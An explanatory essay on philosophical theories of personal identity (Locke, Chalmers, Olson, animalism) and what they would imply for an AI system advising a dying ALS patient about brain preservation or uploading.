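# How AI systems answer questions of personal identity when they act out of care for people

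## Why an AI that cares for people needs a view of what a person is

Personal identity in philosophy concerns what it takes for a person to continue existing over time, and what would end her existence. Philosophers have discussed the subject since at least Plato, who asked whether we outlast our deaths. For most of that time the hardest cases were imaginary, because a person's body, brain and memories nearly always stay together until she dies. Now a few organisations preserve the brains of the dead in the hope of later revival, and people ask AI systems about illness and death. An AI system meant to act out of care for people will therefore meet cases in which it is unclear whether the person it cares for would still exist afterwards. Philosophers disagree about such cases, and current models also give different answers.

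### A dying patient's choice

A woman in her fifties with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), an incurable disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, might ask an AI system which of three options she should choose. She can no longer speak, so she types her questions. The first option is ordinary care, which would give her perhaps six more months, with a feeding tube, relief of her symptoms, and help with breathing if she wants it. The second is a planned death followed at once by brain preservation. The third, if the technology existed, would be a destructive scan, in which a machine would destroy her brain while recording its structure and a computer would then run an emulation built from the recording.

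Apart from the scan, this has already happened. In *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*, German, Grotemeyer and colleagues (2026) describe a woman with ALS whom they treated at a university hospital in Germany. They discussed tube feeding, ventilation and palliative care with her and, after she raised it herself, the legal position on assisted suicide. At an earlier visit they had offered her three options: no brain donation, ordinary donation for research (which destroys the tissue), or long-term preservation of the whole brain. She chose preservation, and later died by assisted suicide.

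The doctors worded the offer carefully and gave her no recommendation. They told her that some people speculate it might one day be possible "to read out memories collected during a person's lifetime or to restore brain function". They left open whether *she* would be there if the function came back. Sparks Brain Preservation, a US non-profit that offers chemical preservation of the brain for $45,000, says on its *Services* page that the procedure gives the person "a potential chance at revival". That wording implies that the same person would be there afterwards.

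Now suppose the AI system's whole instruction is to do what is good for her. Under ordinary care that is clear enough, since she is the one who gets the six months. For the scan, a little arithmetic shows how much is missing. Let p be the chance that the scan and the emulation work as planned, V the length of good life the emulation would then have, and v the good time under ordinary care that she would give up. Let q be the probability that the being in the computer is her. If only her own good counts, the scan beats ordinary care when

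p × q × V > v

Suppose p is one in ten, V is forty years and v is half a year (the numbers are made up). If q is 1, the scan offers her an expected four years instead of six months, and a caring adviser would urge her to take it. If q is 0, the scan takes six months from her and gives her nothing, even if the emulation does well. The break-even point is q = 0.125. Improving the scanner raises p but doesn't help anyone measure q. Some philosophers deny that q has a definite value, or that it is what she should care about, and an adviser who agreed with them would need a different formula. An adviser can't work out which formula to use just from the instruction to do what is good for her.

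The choice is hers, but she has asked the AI system for advice, and what she wants depends on the same question. If she wants to see her daughter grow up, she needs to know whether the one watching would be her. The essay *a case for developing aldehyde stabilized cryopreservation*, which favours one preservation method, puts the worry about emulation in the first person: wouldn't it be "just a copy" of me? The best answer to her may well be an honest account of the disagreement, but to give one, the AI system has to know what the disagreement is about. It will also sometimes have to act for people who cannot answer because they are unconscious or their brains are in storage.

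### Being the same and being exactly alike

"The same" can mean exactly alike, or it can mean one and the same thing, which is called numerical identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* gives the example of identical twins, who may resemble each other closely but are two people with separate lives. Conversely, the patient at five and the patient at fifty have little in common, yet nearly everyone would agree that they are one person. An emulation could therefore share all her memories, her jokes and her taste in music, and it would still be an open question whether it *is* her. A psychological theory may hold that the right sort of likeness, inherited in the right way, makes it her, but that is a substantive claim that needs an argument.

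Everyday speech blurs the difference between changing and ceasing to exist. People say that someone is "not the same person" since a stroke when they mean that her character has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out that such a remark presupposes that she still exists, since otherwise there would be nobody to have changed. So if the patient types "I'm afraid I won't be me afterwards", the AI system has to work out whether she fears that she will change or that she will cease to exist, because the two fears call for different replies.

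Care appears to depend on numerical identity. Suppose surgeons are about to put your brain into another person's head, and whoever wakes up will be in terrible pain unless one of you pays a large sum beforehand. If you are both entirely selfish, which of you has a reason to pay seems to depend on who will feel the pain. Death has long been understood as the point after which nobody is numerically identical to the person who lived. On that understanding, asking whether the scan kills the patient is the same as asking whether the emulation is her.

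Evidence of who someone is also differs from what makes them that person. Matching fingerprints can convince a court that the defendant is the burglar, but they don't make him the burglar, since he would still be the burglar if he had later lost his fingers. When an emulation describes the patient's wedding in detail, some philosophers take such memory to be part of what makes it her. Others take it only as evidence that she is present. They consider that evidence reliable in ordinary life but worthless here, because the emulation would give the same description whether or not she had survived.

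### What we are and what makes us last

The question of what we are is also different from the question of what it takes for us to persist. Philosophers have proposed that we are living organisms, things made of the same matter as an organism but distinct from it, brains or parts of brains, souls, or bundles of mental states. A few hold that we do not exist at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal identity, there is "no consensus or even a dominant view".

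The persistence question is which past or future beings are you, and what makes them you. An answer to either this question or the question of what a person is constrains the other without settling it. If a patient is a human organism, it is natural to think she lasts exactly as long as that organism does. But someone who is sure she is a brain still has to decide whether a brain survives having its parts replaced with artificial ones.

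The phrasing of the persistence question also matters. People often ask when a person at one time is the same as a person at another. But a brain in cold storage has no thoughts, so if a person is by definition something that thinks, the brain is not a person now. A rule that only compares persons with persons then cannot determine whether the patient still exists in the storage tank. It is better to ask what it takes for someone who is a person now to exist at another time, whether or not she is a person then. Philosophers faced this problem long ago when considering embryos and patients in a permanent vegetative state.

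### Four cases

Most of the argument about AI systems and survival turns on four cases, three of which have no real counterpart yet.

The *teletransporter* is an imagined machine that scans and destroys a body, then builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. Derek Parfit made it famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where a traveller steps into a booth on Earth and someone exactly like him steps out on Mars. Parfit stipulates that the machine works perfectly, so p in the arithmetic above is 1, and any remaining disagreement has to be about identity or about what matters. The machine might also make two duplicates. This is a case of *branching*, in which one person has two or more equally good successors. Thomas Reid raised much the same puzzle in a 1775 letter to Lord Kames, asking whether several thinking beings formed from the matter of his brain would all be him.

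The scan in the patient's third option is called *destructive uploading*. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, in which six MIT brain researchers give their views, treats the process as hypothetical. Hardly anyone would question that the teletransporter's duplicate on Mars is conscious, because he has a living human brain, but an emulation might behave just like the patient without experiencing anything. Someone can therefore reject uploading because the emulation would be a different person, or because it would not be conscious.

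In *gradual replacement*, surgeons replace the brain's parts one at a time with artificial parts that do the same work. The patient stays awake and notices nothing. Her brain ends up as artificial as the computer that runs an upload, but nobody destroyed the original at any single moment. The case tests whether it matters how her brain became artificial, or only that it did. Current research is nowhere near this, though *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) lists augmenting living brains, along with freezing and uploading them, among the ways technologists hope to preserve a self.

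The *preserved brain* is the real one. Technicians either cool the tissue with chemicals that limit ice damage or fix it with aldehydes, which lock the proteins in place. Several hundred people are in this state, and nobody has revived any of them. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) asked 334 US physicians how likely it was that a brain preserved within minutes of death, with its fine structure intact, would keep enough of the information behind memory and personality to make revival possible. The median answer was 25.5%. (Kendziorra works at a foundation for biostasis, another name for preservation, and so has a stake in the subject.) Real conditions are often worse. In the case that German and colleagues reported, the autopsy took place 20 hours after death. Under the electron microscope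 they could still make out synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, but they also saw extensive damage to the surrounding tissue.

The survey figure is evidence about p, but not about q. The question the physicians were asked even used the words "revive this patient", which assumes that whoever woke up would be the patient. Much would depend on the method. If future doctors repaired the original tissue, she would wake with the brain she has now. If they could only scan it and run the result on a computer, this would be destructive uploading with a long delay between preservation and scanning.

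| Case | The original brain | What exists at the end | Main thing in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter | The machine destroys it | A living human body made of new matter | Whether an exact duplicate is the traveller |
| Destructive uploading | The scan destroys it | A running computer emulation | Whether the emulation is conscious, and whether it is her |
| Gradual replacement | It gives way part by part | A working artificial brain | Whether a gradual route preserves what a sudden one would lose |
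| Preserved brain | It stays, but inactive | Stored tissue, perhaps a revival | Whether enough structure is left, and how revival would work |

### Where a model's answer comes from

A language model will answer questions about any of these cases, often fluently, and it helps to know where those answers come from.

Developers first train a language model to predict text, adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the words that actually come next in a huge body of writing. Writing about survival ranges from philosophy papers and hospital ethics to science fiction, forum arguments about cryonics and sales pages. The model learns less an opinion than an ability to continue many different conversations on the subject, and it produces common positions more readily than rare ones. Most philosophers who have written about personal identity since the early twentieth century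 favour some version of the psychological view, on which a person continues as long as her memories, character and other mental states continue in the right way. One might therefore expect models to favour it too, though everyday talk of "copies" pushes them the other way.

Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, on ratings of its answers, or on documents that describe the character they want it to have. At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith works on Claude's "character/constitution/spec", according to the introduction to Forethought's podcast interview *consciousness and competition*. A developer could write a theory of personal identity into such a character document, but training can also change the model's answers about identity without anyone intending it. Training a model to be even-handed on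 disputed questions will probably make it list the views without choosing one, and training it to comfort the bereaved might make it more willing to tell a widow that her husband's upload is her husband.

Developers can check whether an answer in mathematics or code is right and train on the result. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, calls the lack of any such check on philosophical answers the biggest part of the challenge. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, doubts that every philosophical question even has an objectively correct answer. He describes philosophy as, among other things, the way we extend a concept from the cases we learned it on to cases unlike any of them. We have to extend "same person" in this way because we learned to use it where body, brain and memory go together, and the four cases separate them. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do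 "human-like philosophy", his term for extending concepts to new cases in ways humans would endorse on reflection. He expects advanced models to be *able* to do this, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it when it matters.

The last influence on the answer is the prompt. "Will I wake up after the scan?" and "Will the copy be me?" describe the same event, but the word "copy" in the second question already suggests that the answer is no. The company that deploys the model can also add instructions, and a hospital's would presumably differ from those of a firm that sells preservation. Models' outputs usually involve some randomness too, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A single reply is therefore weak evidence of how a model would generally answer. It is even weaker evidence of what the model would do in a task where nobody mentioned identity, such as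 dividing a budget between living patients and preserved ones.

The model's wording can also influence the patient. Carlsmith notes that an AI system can often ask people what they want, but in some cases how it phrases the question will determine their answer. A patient asked "Would you like to wake up in a computer?" may agree to something she would refuse if asked "Would you like us to build a replica of you after you die?"

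A model's view of human survival, the subject so far, is separate from its view of its own identity. Developers run one model in many conversations at once, copy it, retrain it and retire it, so branching is routine for the system, though imaginary for the patient it advises. One comment under Carlsmith's essay is signed as a Claude system that keeps working across many sessions, with summaries in place of its full records. The commenter writes that after each such loss, "I have to reason my way back to myself". This has no direct bearing on ALS patients. Different kinds of being may persist in different ways, and philosophers have long allowed that the conditions for a god or an angel to survive might differ from those for a human. A model could consistently treat itself as a character that survives in every copy and the patient as an organism that dies in the scanner. Asking a model whether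 *it* would survive deletion therefore doesn't settle the patient's question of whether she would survive the scan.

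## The view that a person survives wherever the mind continues

On the psychological view, the ALS patient could survive the scan if her mind carried on in the computer in the right way. If surgeons moved her brain into another woman's head, whoever woke up would remember the patient's wedding, ask for her daughter and feel certain of being the patient, and most people are inclined to agree with her. Philosophers have spent more than three centuries trying to turn that reaction into a theory, and those who accept the theory still disagree about whether the patient would survive the scan.

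### Locke's account and its repair

John Locke, in *An essay concerning human understanding*, distinguished being the same man from being the same person. For Locke, a man is a living animal, which stays the same as long as one life continues through changes of matter, as an oak does. A person is a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself" at different times, and it remains the same person as far back as its consciousness of past thoughts and actions extends. On this view, a person can survive a change of substance if the same consciousness continues. Locke imagined a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body and bringing the prince's memories with it. He thought the man in the cobbler's body would be the same person as the prince, and answerable for what the prince had done, although the neighbours would take him for the same cobbler.

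Locke called "person" a forensic term, one tied to questions of blame, reward and happiness. He held that each of us is concerned for whatever shares our consciousness. In his example, if a woman's consciousness went with her severed little finger, the finger would be the person, and what happened to the rest of the body would no longer concern her. The view is attractive to an adviser who acts out of care because on this view the patient is wherever her experiences and her concern for herself are.

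If consciousness of the past means memory, forgetting creates a problem for Locke's rule. Thomas Reid, in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), described a boy who is beaten for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy standard as a young officer, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the beating, while the general remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the beating. By Locke's rule the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, yet the general is not the boy. That is impossible, because if a = b and b = c, then a = c. Locke had accepted that someone who irretrievably forgets an action is no longer the person who did it, only the same man, and he noted that the law does not punish the sober man for what the madman did. This doesn't resolve Reid's objection, because the general is still linked to the boy through the officer. The simple memory account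 also implies that you are not the person who slept in your bed last night during dreamless sleep, since nobody can recall it.

Joseph Butler objected in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736) that the account is circular. He argued that consciousness of being the same person presupposes that one is the same person, so it cannot be what makes one the same. Remembering a wedding ordinarily means remembering being there oneself. We therefore can't say whether the emulation remembers the patient's wedding, or only seems to, until we know whether the emulation is the patient, and that is the question we wanted to use memory to answer.

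Sydney Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, answered the charge of circularity with the concept of quasi-memory. A quasi-memory is like a memory, including the sense of recalling an event "from the inside", but the original experience could have been anyone's. An investigator could in principle confirm a quasi-memory by tracing its causes back to an earlier experience, without first deciding whose experience it was.

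The modern version extends the view from memory to mental states in general, using two definitions given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A later being is *psychologically connected* with you if her mental states are largely caused, in the right way, by the ones you are in now. She is *psychologically continuous* with you if a chain of such connections, of any length, links her to you. The general is continuous with the boy because each is connected with the officer. The sleeper now counts as you too, since you held most of this morning's beliefs all night, and they persisted because you already had them.

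Much now depends on what counts as "the right kind of cause". Alexander Pruss (2024), in *Appropriateness of memory chains*, imagines that Alice and Bob both lose all their memories, after which the person in Alice's body reads Bob's vivid diary and gains apparent memories of his life. Bob's experiences did cause those apparent memories, through the diary, but few would conclude that this person is Bob. In a similar case from Shoemaker, I tell you about an event, forget it completely, and then learn of it again from you. My knowledge goes back to my own experience, yet I don't remember the event. Shoemaker admits that it is easier to judge such cases than to say in general what the right kind of cause is.

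Before it can advise the patient, an AI system that holds the psychological view also needs an opinion about which kinds of cause can link the earlier mind to the later one. A brain scan is like a diary in that, for a while, only a record links the two minds. Unlike a diary, the scan captures the structure that produces her memories, along with habits and skills she could never have written down. Psychological theorists disagree about whether a person would survive having her brain's contents copied into another brain. Shoemaker came to think that she would, while Peter Unger, who also holds a psychological view, thinks that she would not. David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, cites a 2009 survey of professional philosophers. Among those who favoured a psychological view, 67% accepted or leaned towards the answer that a traveller survives the teletransporter, and 22% that he dies.

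### Replacing a brain one hundredth at a time

Chalmers approaches uploading through a thought experiment in which a person, Dave, seems likely to survive. Each month, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that respond to every input exactly as the old tissue did. After 100 months, none of his biological brain is left.

Chalmers first argues that Dave stays conscious. If consciousness vanished suddenly when one component went in, surgeons could split that component into ten smaller ones and insert them one at a time. They could keep splitting whichever piece made the difference, until replacing a single neuron or less separated a full mental life from none. If consciousness faded instead, Dave might at some stage see in black and white while insisting that colours looked as rich as ever. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe and concludes that consciousness very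 probably stays throughout. The argument assumes that circuits can reproduce everything relevant that neurons do. Given that assumption, someone who thinks only living tissue can be conscious has to accept one of the two strange outcomes.

The argument about identity comes next. Write Dave₀ for Dave before the first operation and Daveₙ for the patient after n months.

1. For every n below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
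2. If each Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ, then Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
3. Therefore Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

The second premise only applies the rule that Reid used against Locke, so critics of this argument attack the first. They can say that one of the operations kills Dave, but surgeons could make the steps smaller until losing a single neuron would have to be fatal, and everyone loses neurons. Or they can compare the argument to the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand, and say that survival comes in degrees. Dave would survive almost completely from one month to the next but less and less over the years, so the surgeons would slowly kill him. Chalmers replies that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains might then be slowly killing us too.

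In a variation that leaves less room for doubt, the surgeons work over a few hours while Dave stays awake, so his experience continues unbroken from each moment to the next. If it is continuous at every step, it is continuous throughout and forms a single stream of consciousness. Chalmers finds it hard to see how a person could fail to survive if his stream of consciousness continues.

None of this yet covers the patient's scan, which would replace the whole brain at once. To get there Chalmers adds a second argument:

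1. Dave survives gradual uploading.
2. If he survives gradual uploading, he survives instant uploading.
3. Therefore he survives instant uploading.

To support the second premise, Chalmers imagines the surgeons replacing the brain over hours, then minutes, then seconds, and asks why the final step to an instant should matter. He thinks critics' best reply is to grant the first premise and reject the second. They can say that the half-replaced brains in between are essential to passing the person on. A ship whose crew renews its planks one by one is plausibly still the same ship, while a replica built from scratch is arguably a new one. Chalmers leans towards the view that a person survives both gradual and instant replacement, but he is confident only about the gradual kind and writes that he would hesitate before a destructive scan.

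### Whether the slow route is any safer

Many people who have thought about uploading also prefer the slow route. Keith Wiley, a fellow of the Brain Preservation Foundation, and Randal Koene, the founder of an organisation devoted to brain emulation, think this is a mistake. Their 2016 paper, *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argues that a person survives both procedures or neither. They stipulate that both produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They then connect the two through an intermediate case, *instantaneous replacement*, in which tiny devices learn what each neuron does and then all take over at once.

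They say that a scan differs from instantaneous replacement only in distance. The scan's new brain might stand across the room, while each replacement device sits roughly 10 to 100 microns from its neuron. In both procedures, the neuron's function jumps across a gap, and Wiley has calculated that the small jumps add up to at least hundreds of kilometres over a whole brain. A supporter of gradual replacement would have to name a distance at which survival stops, or say, for example, that one of two identical brains is 80% the original person and the other, built further away, is 30%.

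Instantaneous replacement differs from slow replacement in speed, and the same questions arise about any cut-off between them. Even the "slow" procedure is fast, since surgeons would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second around the clock to finish in 100 days. Wiley and Koene deny that they are repeating the puzzle of the heap. Everyone agrees that a mound is a heap and a single grain is not, but the dispute here is over whether the two ends differ at all.

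Their argument works well against anyone who objects to the scan only because it is too fast or moves the mind too far. It is weaker against a critic who thinks the intermediate brains are essential, because that critic cares about overlap between old and new parts, not speed. A technician could scan a preserved brain over fifty years without any new part ever working beside an old one. The identical end products don't settle the matter either. If a duplicate of the patient formed by chance, with no causal link to her, it would match the emulation in every detail, but the psychological view would still count it as somebody else, because on that view how a mind came about matters as well as what it is like.

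Wiley and Koene recommend the hopeful answer, that people survive both procedures. They compare a person to a book, which exists as long as there is a copy. But that is a claim about a pattern, and two things that share a pattern may be exactly alike without being the same thing.

### A cure for death

Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who campaigns for brain preservation, makes the boldest case for this view in *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010). He begins with a man who has an aneurysm deep in his brain. A surgeon offers to cool him to 10°C and stop his blood flow for an hour, during which his neurons would stop communicating. The man decides that nobody could survive that, refuses, and dies. The operation is real, and hundreds of reports describe patients who lived well after it. Hayworth expects our grandchildren to see us as we see that man, and to ask why we did not have our brains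 chemically preserved and embedded in plastic, to wait for machines that could slice them, image them at five-nanometre resolution and run the result in a robot body.

The surgery shows that a person can survive a complete halt in her brain activity. An unbroken stream of consciousness therefore can't be necessary for survival, though it may be enough, as Chalmers argues. But the same brain restarts after the operation. Someone who thinks that the patient is her brain, or her living body, can accept that every such patient survives and still refuse the scan.

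Hayworth therefore needs a further argument about which part of the mind makes someone who she is. He separates the "POVself", the experience of the moment, from the "MEMself", the memories, skills and habits stored in the brain's connections over a lifetime. The POVself, he argues, holds very little and misses a great deal. A man hiking alone could have a stroke that destroyed his understanding of speech and not notice until he got home and his wife spoke to him. Clive Wearing, who lost his memories of past events to brain damage and cannot form new ones, filled notebooks with claims to have just become conscious for the first time, yet seemed quite normal while he played the piano. Hayworth concludes that the feeling of being *me* at each moment is an illusion and that the MEMself, which a good enough scan would copy, is what sets a person apart.

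The examples support Hayworth's claim that people are poor judges of what they have lost, but they don't show that whatever has her MEMself is her. Chalmers points out that a molecule-for-molecule twin would have the same organisation as he does, yet if someone killed him and spared the twin, he would not survive. Hayworth could answer that the upload, unlike the twin, gets its memories from the original, but that brings back the question about the right kind of cause. He also concedes that science supplies facts and that each of us must decide what to count as our true self, so a person could refuse uploading without making a philosophical mistake.

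Hayworth accepts that his view allows several copies of one person. In his thought experiment, John agrees, before a machine copies him, that it makes no difference which of the two Johns a researcher later jabs with a pin. After the copying, the John who is about to be jabbed is afraid and the other is relieved. Hayworth takes this as proof that human concern for the self is illogical. The psychological view can explain their reactions more charitably. Once the two have separated, each John's present thoughts will shape only his own later thoughts, so he has a link to his own future that he lacks to the other's.

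### When there are two successors

The two Johns raise the best-known objection to the psychological view. Surgeons sometimes remove one hemisphere of a brain to treat severe epilepsy, and the patient survives. If they instead moved each hemisphere into a different empty head, both people who woke up would be psychologically continuous with the original patient. If continuity were enough for identity, both would be her, and so they would be identical with each other. But they are two people. Locke accepted that one person could have two bodies if the same consciousness worked them by turns, but his answer doesn't apply here because these two don't share a consciousness after the operation.

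Uploading would make the problem of duplicates routine, since a computer can run the same file twice and a scan might leave the brain intact. Chalmers bases an argument against survival on the second possibility. If the scan spared Dave's brain, we would naturally say that the biological Dave was Dave and the digital one was a copy. But if the digital one isn't Dave in that case, it is hard to see why destroying the brain would make him Dave.

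One reply adds a no-rival clause, under which a later being is you only if she is continuous with you and nobody else is at that time. Shoemaker's 1970 paper has a version of it, in which a chain of quasi-memory guarantees identity as long as the chain has not branched. The clause removes the contradiction, but it implies that the woman with the divided brain dies if both halves survive, although she would have lived if one had been destroyed. And if copying a brain's contents counts as the right kind of cause, a scan that did the patient no physical harm would end her existence as soon as the copy woke up. A variant called the closest-continuer theory avoids that result by identifying the patient with the better candidate, so she remains the woman in the bed for as long as that woman exists. On either version, whether someone survives can still depend on events elsewhere.

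The other reply accepts that people can branch. David Lewis and others proposed that two people were there all along, sharing one body and one set of thoughts until the operation separated them, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Wiley and Koene say instead that one mind splits into descendants with equal claims to the original. Chalmers considers branching the best reply for someone who believes in uploading, but he asks whether the digital Dave would then have the same right as the biological one to Dave's possessions and friends. If a person survives as each of two people, surviving as someone is no longer the same as being identical with them, unless two people were there from the start, and Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters.

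The objection shows that continuity alone cannot be identity. It gives weaker support to the claim that the patient would die in a scan that left a single successor, because she could survive such a scan under either reply.

### What an AI system with this view would do

If an AI system cared for the patient, held the psychological view, and accepted a faithful scan as the right kind of cause, it would treat the teletransporter as a means of transport and ask mainly about its safety record. It would also ask whether the machine could produce two travellers. If its view included a no-rival clause, a second duplicate would be as bad for her as a failed transmission, and the system should work equally hard to prevent either. If it instead accepted branching, it would warn her that two women might return to the same husband and bank account. Once two people existed, it would have reason to care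 for both, and no reason to get rid of one to settle the question of identity.

For **destructive uploading**, the view sets q to 1 in the earlier arithmetic. The scan then beats six months of ordinary care whenever p × 40 years exceeds half a year, that is, whenever p is above one in eighty. Here p has to include the chance that the emulation is conscious, since forty years without experience would be worth nothing to her. Even so, the threshold is low, and the system could end up urging a dying woman to give up her last months for a procedure that would probably fail, based on a philosophical view she may not share.

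A system that holds this view would recommend **gradual replacement** most readily. The procedure normally leaves no second person who could also claim to be her, and Chalmers calls it the safest form of uploading. How long she should wait is harder to say. A system persuaded by Wiley and Koene would see no benefit in gradual replacement beyond its technical reliability, and would not let her die of ALS waiting for it when a good scan was available. If it had any doubt that instant uploading preserves a person as well as gradual uploading does, it would give gradual replacement some extra weight.

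A **preserved brain** has no thoughts, and neither does the brain of Hayworth's surgical patient at 10°C. The system would care whether the preserved tissue still holds the structure behind the patient's memories and character. It would judge preservation methods by how well they keep that structure, even if the cells could never live again, and it would accept a scan of the tissue as readily as its repair. It would no longer have reason to guard the tissue after information-theoretic death, when no possible technology could recover the structure. Until then, it would also have to watch for rivals. Chalmers describes a future in which technicians run a series of better and better uploads from one stored brain and finally revive the brain itself. Someone who accepts branching could welcome all of them. Under a no-rival clause, the patient might not survive once there is a second, so her written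 instructions should say whether anyone may run a first, rough emulation while her brain is still in storage.

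## The views on which an upload or duplicate is someone else

Many philosophers think that the being in the computer would not be the patient, however accurate the scan. Some believe that she is a living animal and that an animal can't be turned into data. Others believe she survives only as long as her brain, or some physical process in it, continues. A smaller group believes her survival depends on a fact that no scanner could record. In the 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 17% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards a biological view, 12% a further-fact view and 34% a psychological view. Among those who favoured a biological view, 70% thought that the teletransporter kills the traveller and 12% that he survives.

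### The animal in the chair

Animalism is the view that each of us is a human organism and lasts as long as that organism does. In *An Argument for Animalism* (2003), the philosopher Eric Olson takes this to mean that you and the organism located where you are now are strictly one thing. Animalists can allow that some people, such as gods, are not animals and that some human animals, such as embryos, are not people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014), most animalists think being a person is something like being a teenager, in that an individual can become a person and later stop being one without coming into or going out of existence.

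Olson defends the view with what philosophers call the thinking-animal argument:

1. There is a human animal sitting in your chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. You are the one and only thinking being sitting in your chair.
4. Therefore you are that animal.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the premises. Rejecting the first means denying that organisms exist, which would also rule out most other things we might be, such as beings made of the same matter as an animal.

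Someone who denies the second premise has to explain why a creature with a healthy human brain can't use it to think. Shoemaker's explanation is that a mental state is defined partly by its effects, which have to occur in the same being that has the state. If your cerebrum (the large upper part of the brain) were moved into another head, your beliefs and desires would have their usual effects there. A thinker must therefore be the kind of thing that goes where its psychology goes, and no animal is. But this implies that no animal of any species has ever thought or felt anything, so when a dog seems hungry, the hunger belongs to some other being made of the same matter.

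Denying the third premise means accepting that there are two thinkers in the chair, a person and an animal, with the same thoughts. Each would believe it was the person, on the same evidence, so you could never find out which one you were. Harold Noonan replies that neither thinker is mistaken, because the word "I" refers only to persons, even when an animal says it. But his reply still leaves two thinkers where people normally assume there is one.

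A more damaging objection is that the same argument seems to show that you are a head. There is also a human head in your chair, and it too seems to be thinking, but you can't be both a head and a whole animal. Some animalists reply, following Peter van Inwagen, that the only composite things that exist are living organisms, so strictly speaking there are no heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Olson's admission that this will satisfy only people who already agree with van Inwagen. The thinking-animal argument therefore works better against the view that we are non-animals sharing an animal's matter than against the view that we are brains.

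### Moving the cerebrum

The main argument against animalism uses a brain transplant case in which surgeons move only your cerebrum. Most people say that you would go with it. The animal would stay behind, perhaps still breathing if the surgeons left the lower brain intact, because a detached cerebrum is no more an organism than a detached liver is. You and the animal cannot be the same thing if the two of you can end up in different places.

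Olson answers that you would not go with your cerebrum, and he tries to explain why so many people think otherwise. In real life, anyone who has your memories and character is you, so we rightly treat that match as conclusive evidence. We also care more about what happens to someone's mind than about which animal she is. These habits never mislead us outside fiction, so we trust them in the transplant story too. Olson adds that everyone has to allow exceptions to the rule that you go where your mind goes. The divided brain is one, and the ordinary transplant might be another. He then asks which is most likely: that there are no animals, that no animal can think, that two thinkers are sitting in your chair, or that you would stay behind when your cerebrum was moved.

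This makes the intuition easier to give up, but animalists have other cases to explain. Mark Johnston considers the cerebrum halfway through the operation, when machines keep it alive and it is still thinking. Somebody seems to be there, and if you are the animal left without a cerebrum, that person isn't you. The surgeons would then have created a new person just by cutting away the tissue that supported the cerebrum, and they would destroy that person by putting the cerebrum in a new body.

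The other case is that of conjoined twins with two heads on a single body. Jeff McMahan argues that they are two people but only one animal. Olson relies on the claim that in every actual case we count as many people as there are human animals. Such twins exist, so he can't dismiss the example as science fiction, and to keep his claim he would have to say that they are two overlapping organisms.

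Real cases that involve no mental continuity also support his view. When a man falls into a permanent vegetative state, his family may decide that his life has lost its value, but they don't usually think the living body in the bed is something other than him. Parents looking at an ultrasound of a 12-week foetus readily believe they are seeing someone who will one day go to school.

### The same brain

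McMahan thinks that we are parts of animals, roughly our brains, and Parfit defended a similar view in 2012. This view handles the transplant easily, since the patient goes where the organ goes, and the cerebrum thinking on the operating table is her. But it also has the odd implications that she weighs about three pounds and that her husband has never seen her.

On the brain view, as on animalism, a scan can't move a person into a computer. Olson points out in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that a scan gathers information about a brain but doesn't turn the brain into a computer. The brain stays where it was, whether unharmed, damaged or scattered into atoms. He thinks no material thing can replace all its matter at once. A dog can do so over the years, but at each stage it has to keep some of the matter it had before, so it can't be sent by telegraph. He traces this to a further principle,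 that a thing must help cause its own continued existence, even if it also needs outside help such as food or medical care. The same principle rules out surviving by teletransporter.

Olson also argues that believers in uploading cannot tell a person from a replica. Suppose two societies each have a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before he died. The British society wants to put a long list of questions to a replica, to spare the man himself. The Austrian society wants the real Wittgenstein, to attract visitors. Both would have to load the scan into a computer and run it, so they could do nothing differently to get different results. A psychological theorist can reply that the British plan is impossible, since anyone who gets his mind from Wittgenstein's brain in this way *is* Wittgenstein. Olson thinks the puzzle results from a more basic problem with uploading, which is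 that a person needs continuity of matter to survive.

### If the original walks away

Now suppose that the scanner does the patient no harm. She gets up from the table, and the emulation starts running in the next room. Set out in steps, Chalmers's argument from such a case against surviving any upload is this:

1. If the scan leaves her brain intact, the emulation is not her.
2. If the emulation is not her when the scan leaves her brain intact, it is not her when the scan destroys her brain.
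3. Therefore the emulation is not her when the scan destroys her brain.

The first premise fits how nearly everyone would treat the two of them. The woman who got up from the table would go home to her own house and family, and nobody would ask her to prove they were hers. Olson supports the premise by imagining that kidnappers will scan his brain, leave him unharmed, and then torture either him or the person in the computer, whichever he chooses. For purely selfish reasons, he would far rather they tortured the person in the computer. If he could just as well be either of them afterwards, he ought not to mind which one was tortured.

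The second premise rests on the thought that killing one person can't turn somebody else into her. The machine collects the same data and runs the same program in both cases. The only difference is what happens to the original brain, and that has no effect on the computer.

Someone who accepts branching rejects the first premise, and a closest-continuer theorist rejects the second. Chalmers finds both this argument and the argument from gradual replacement "strongly suggestive", but their conclusions contradict each other, so at least one argument must be unsound. He still leans instinctively towards survival.

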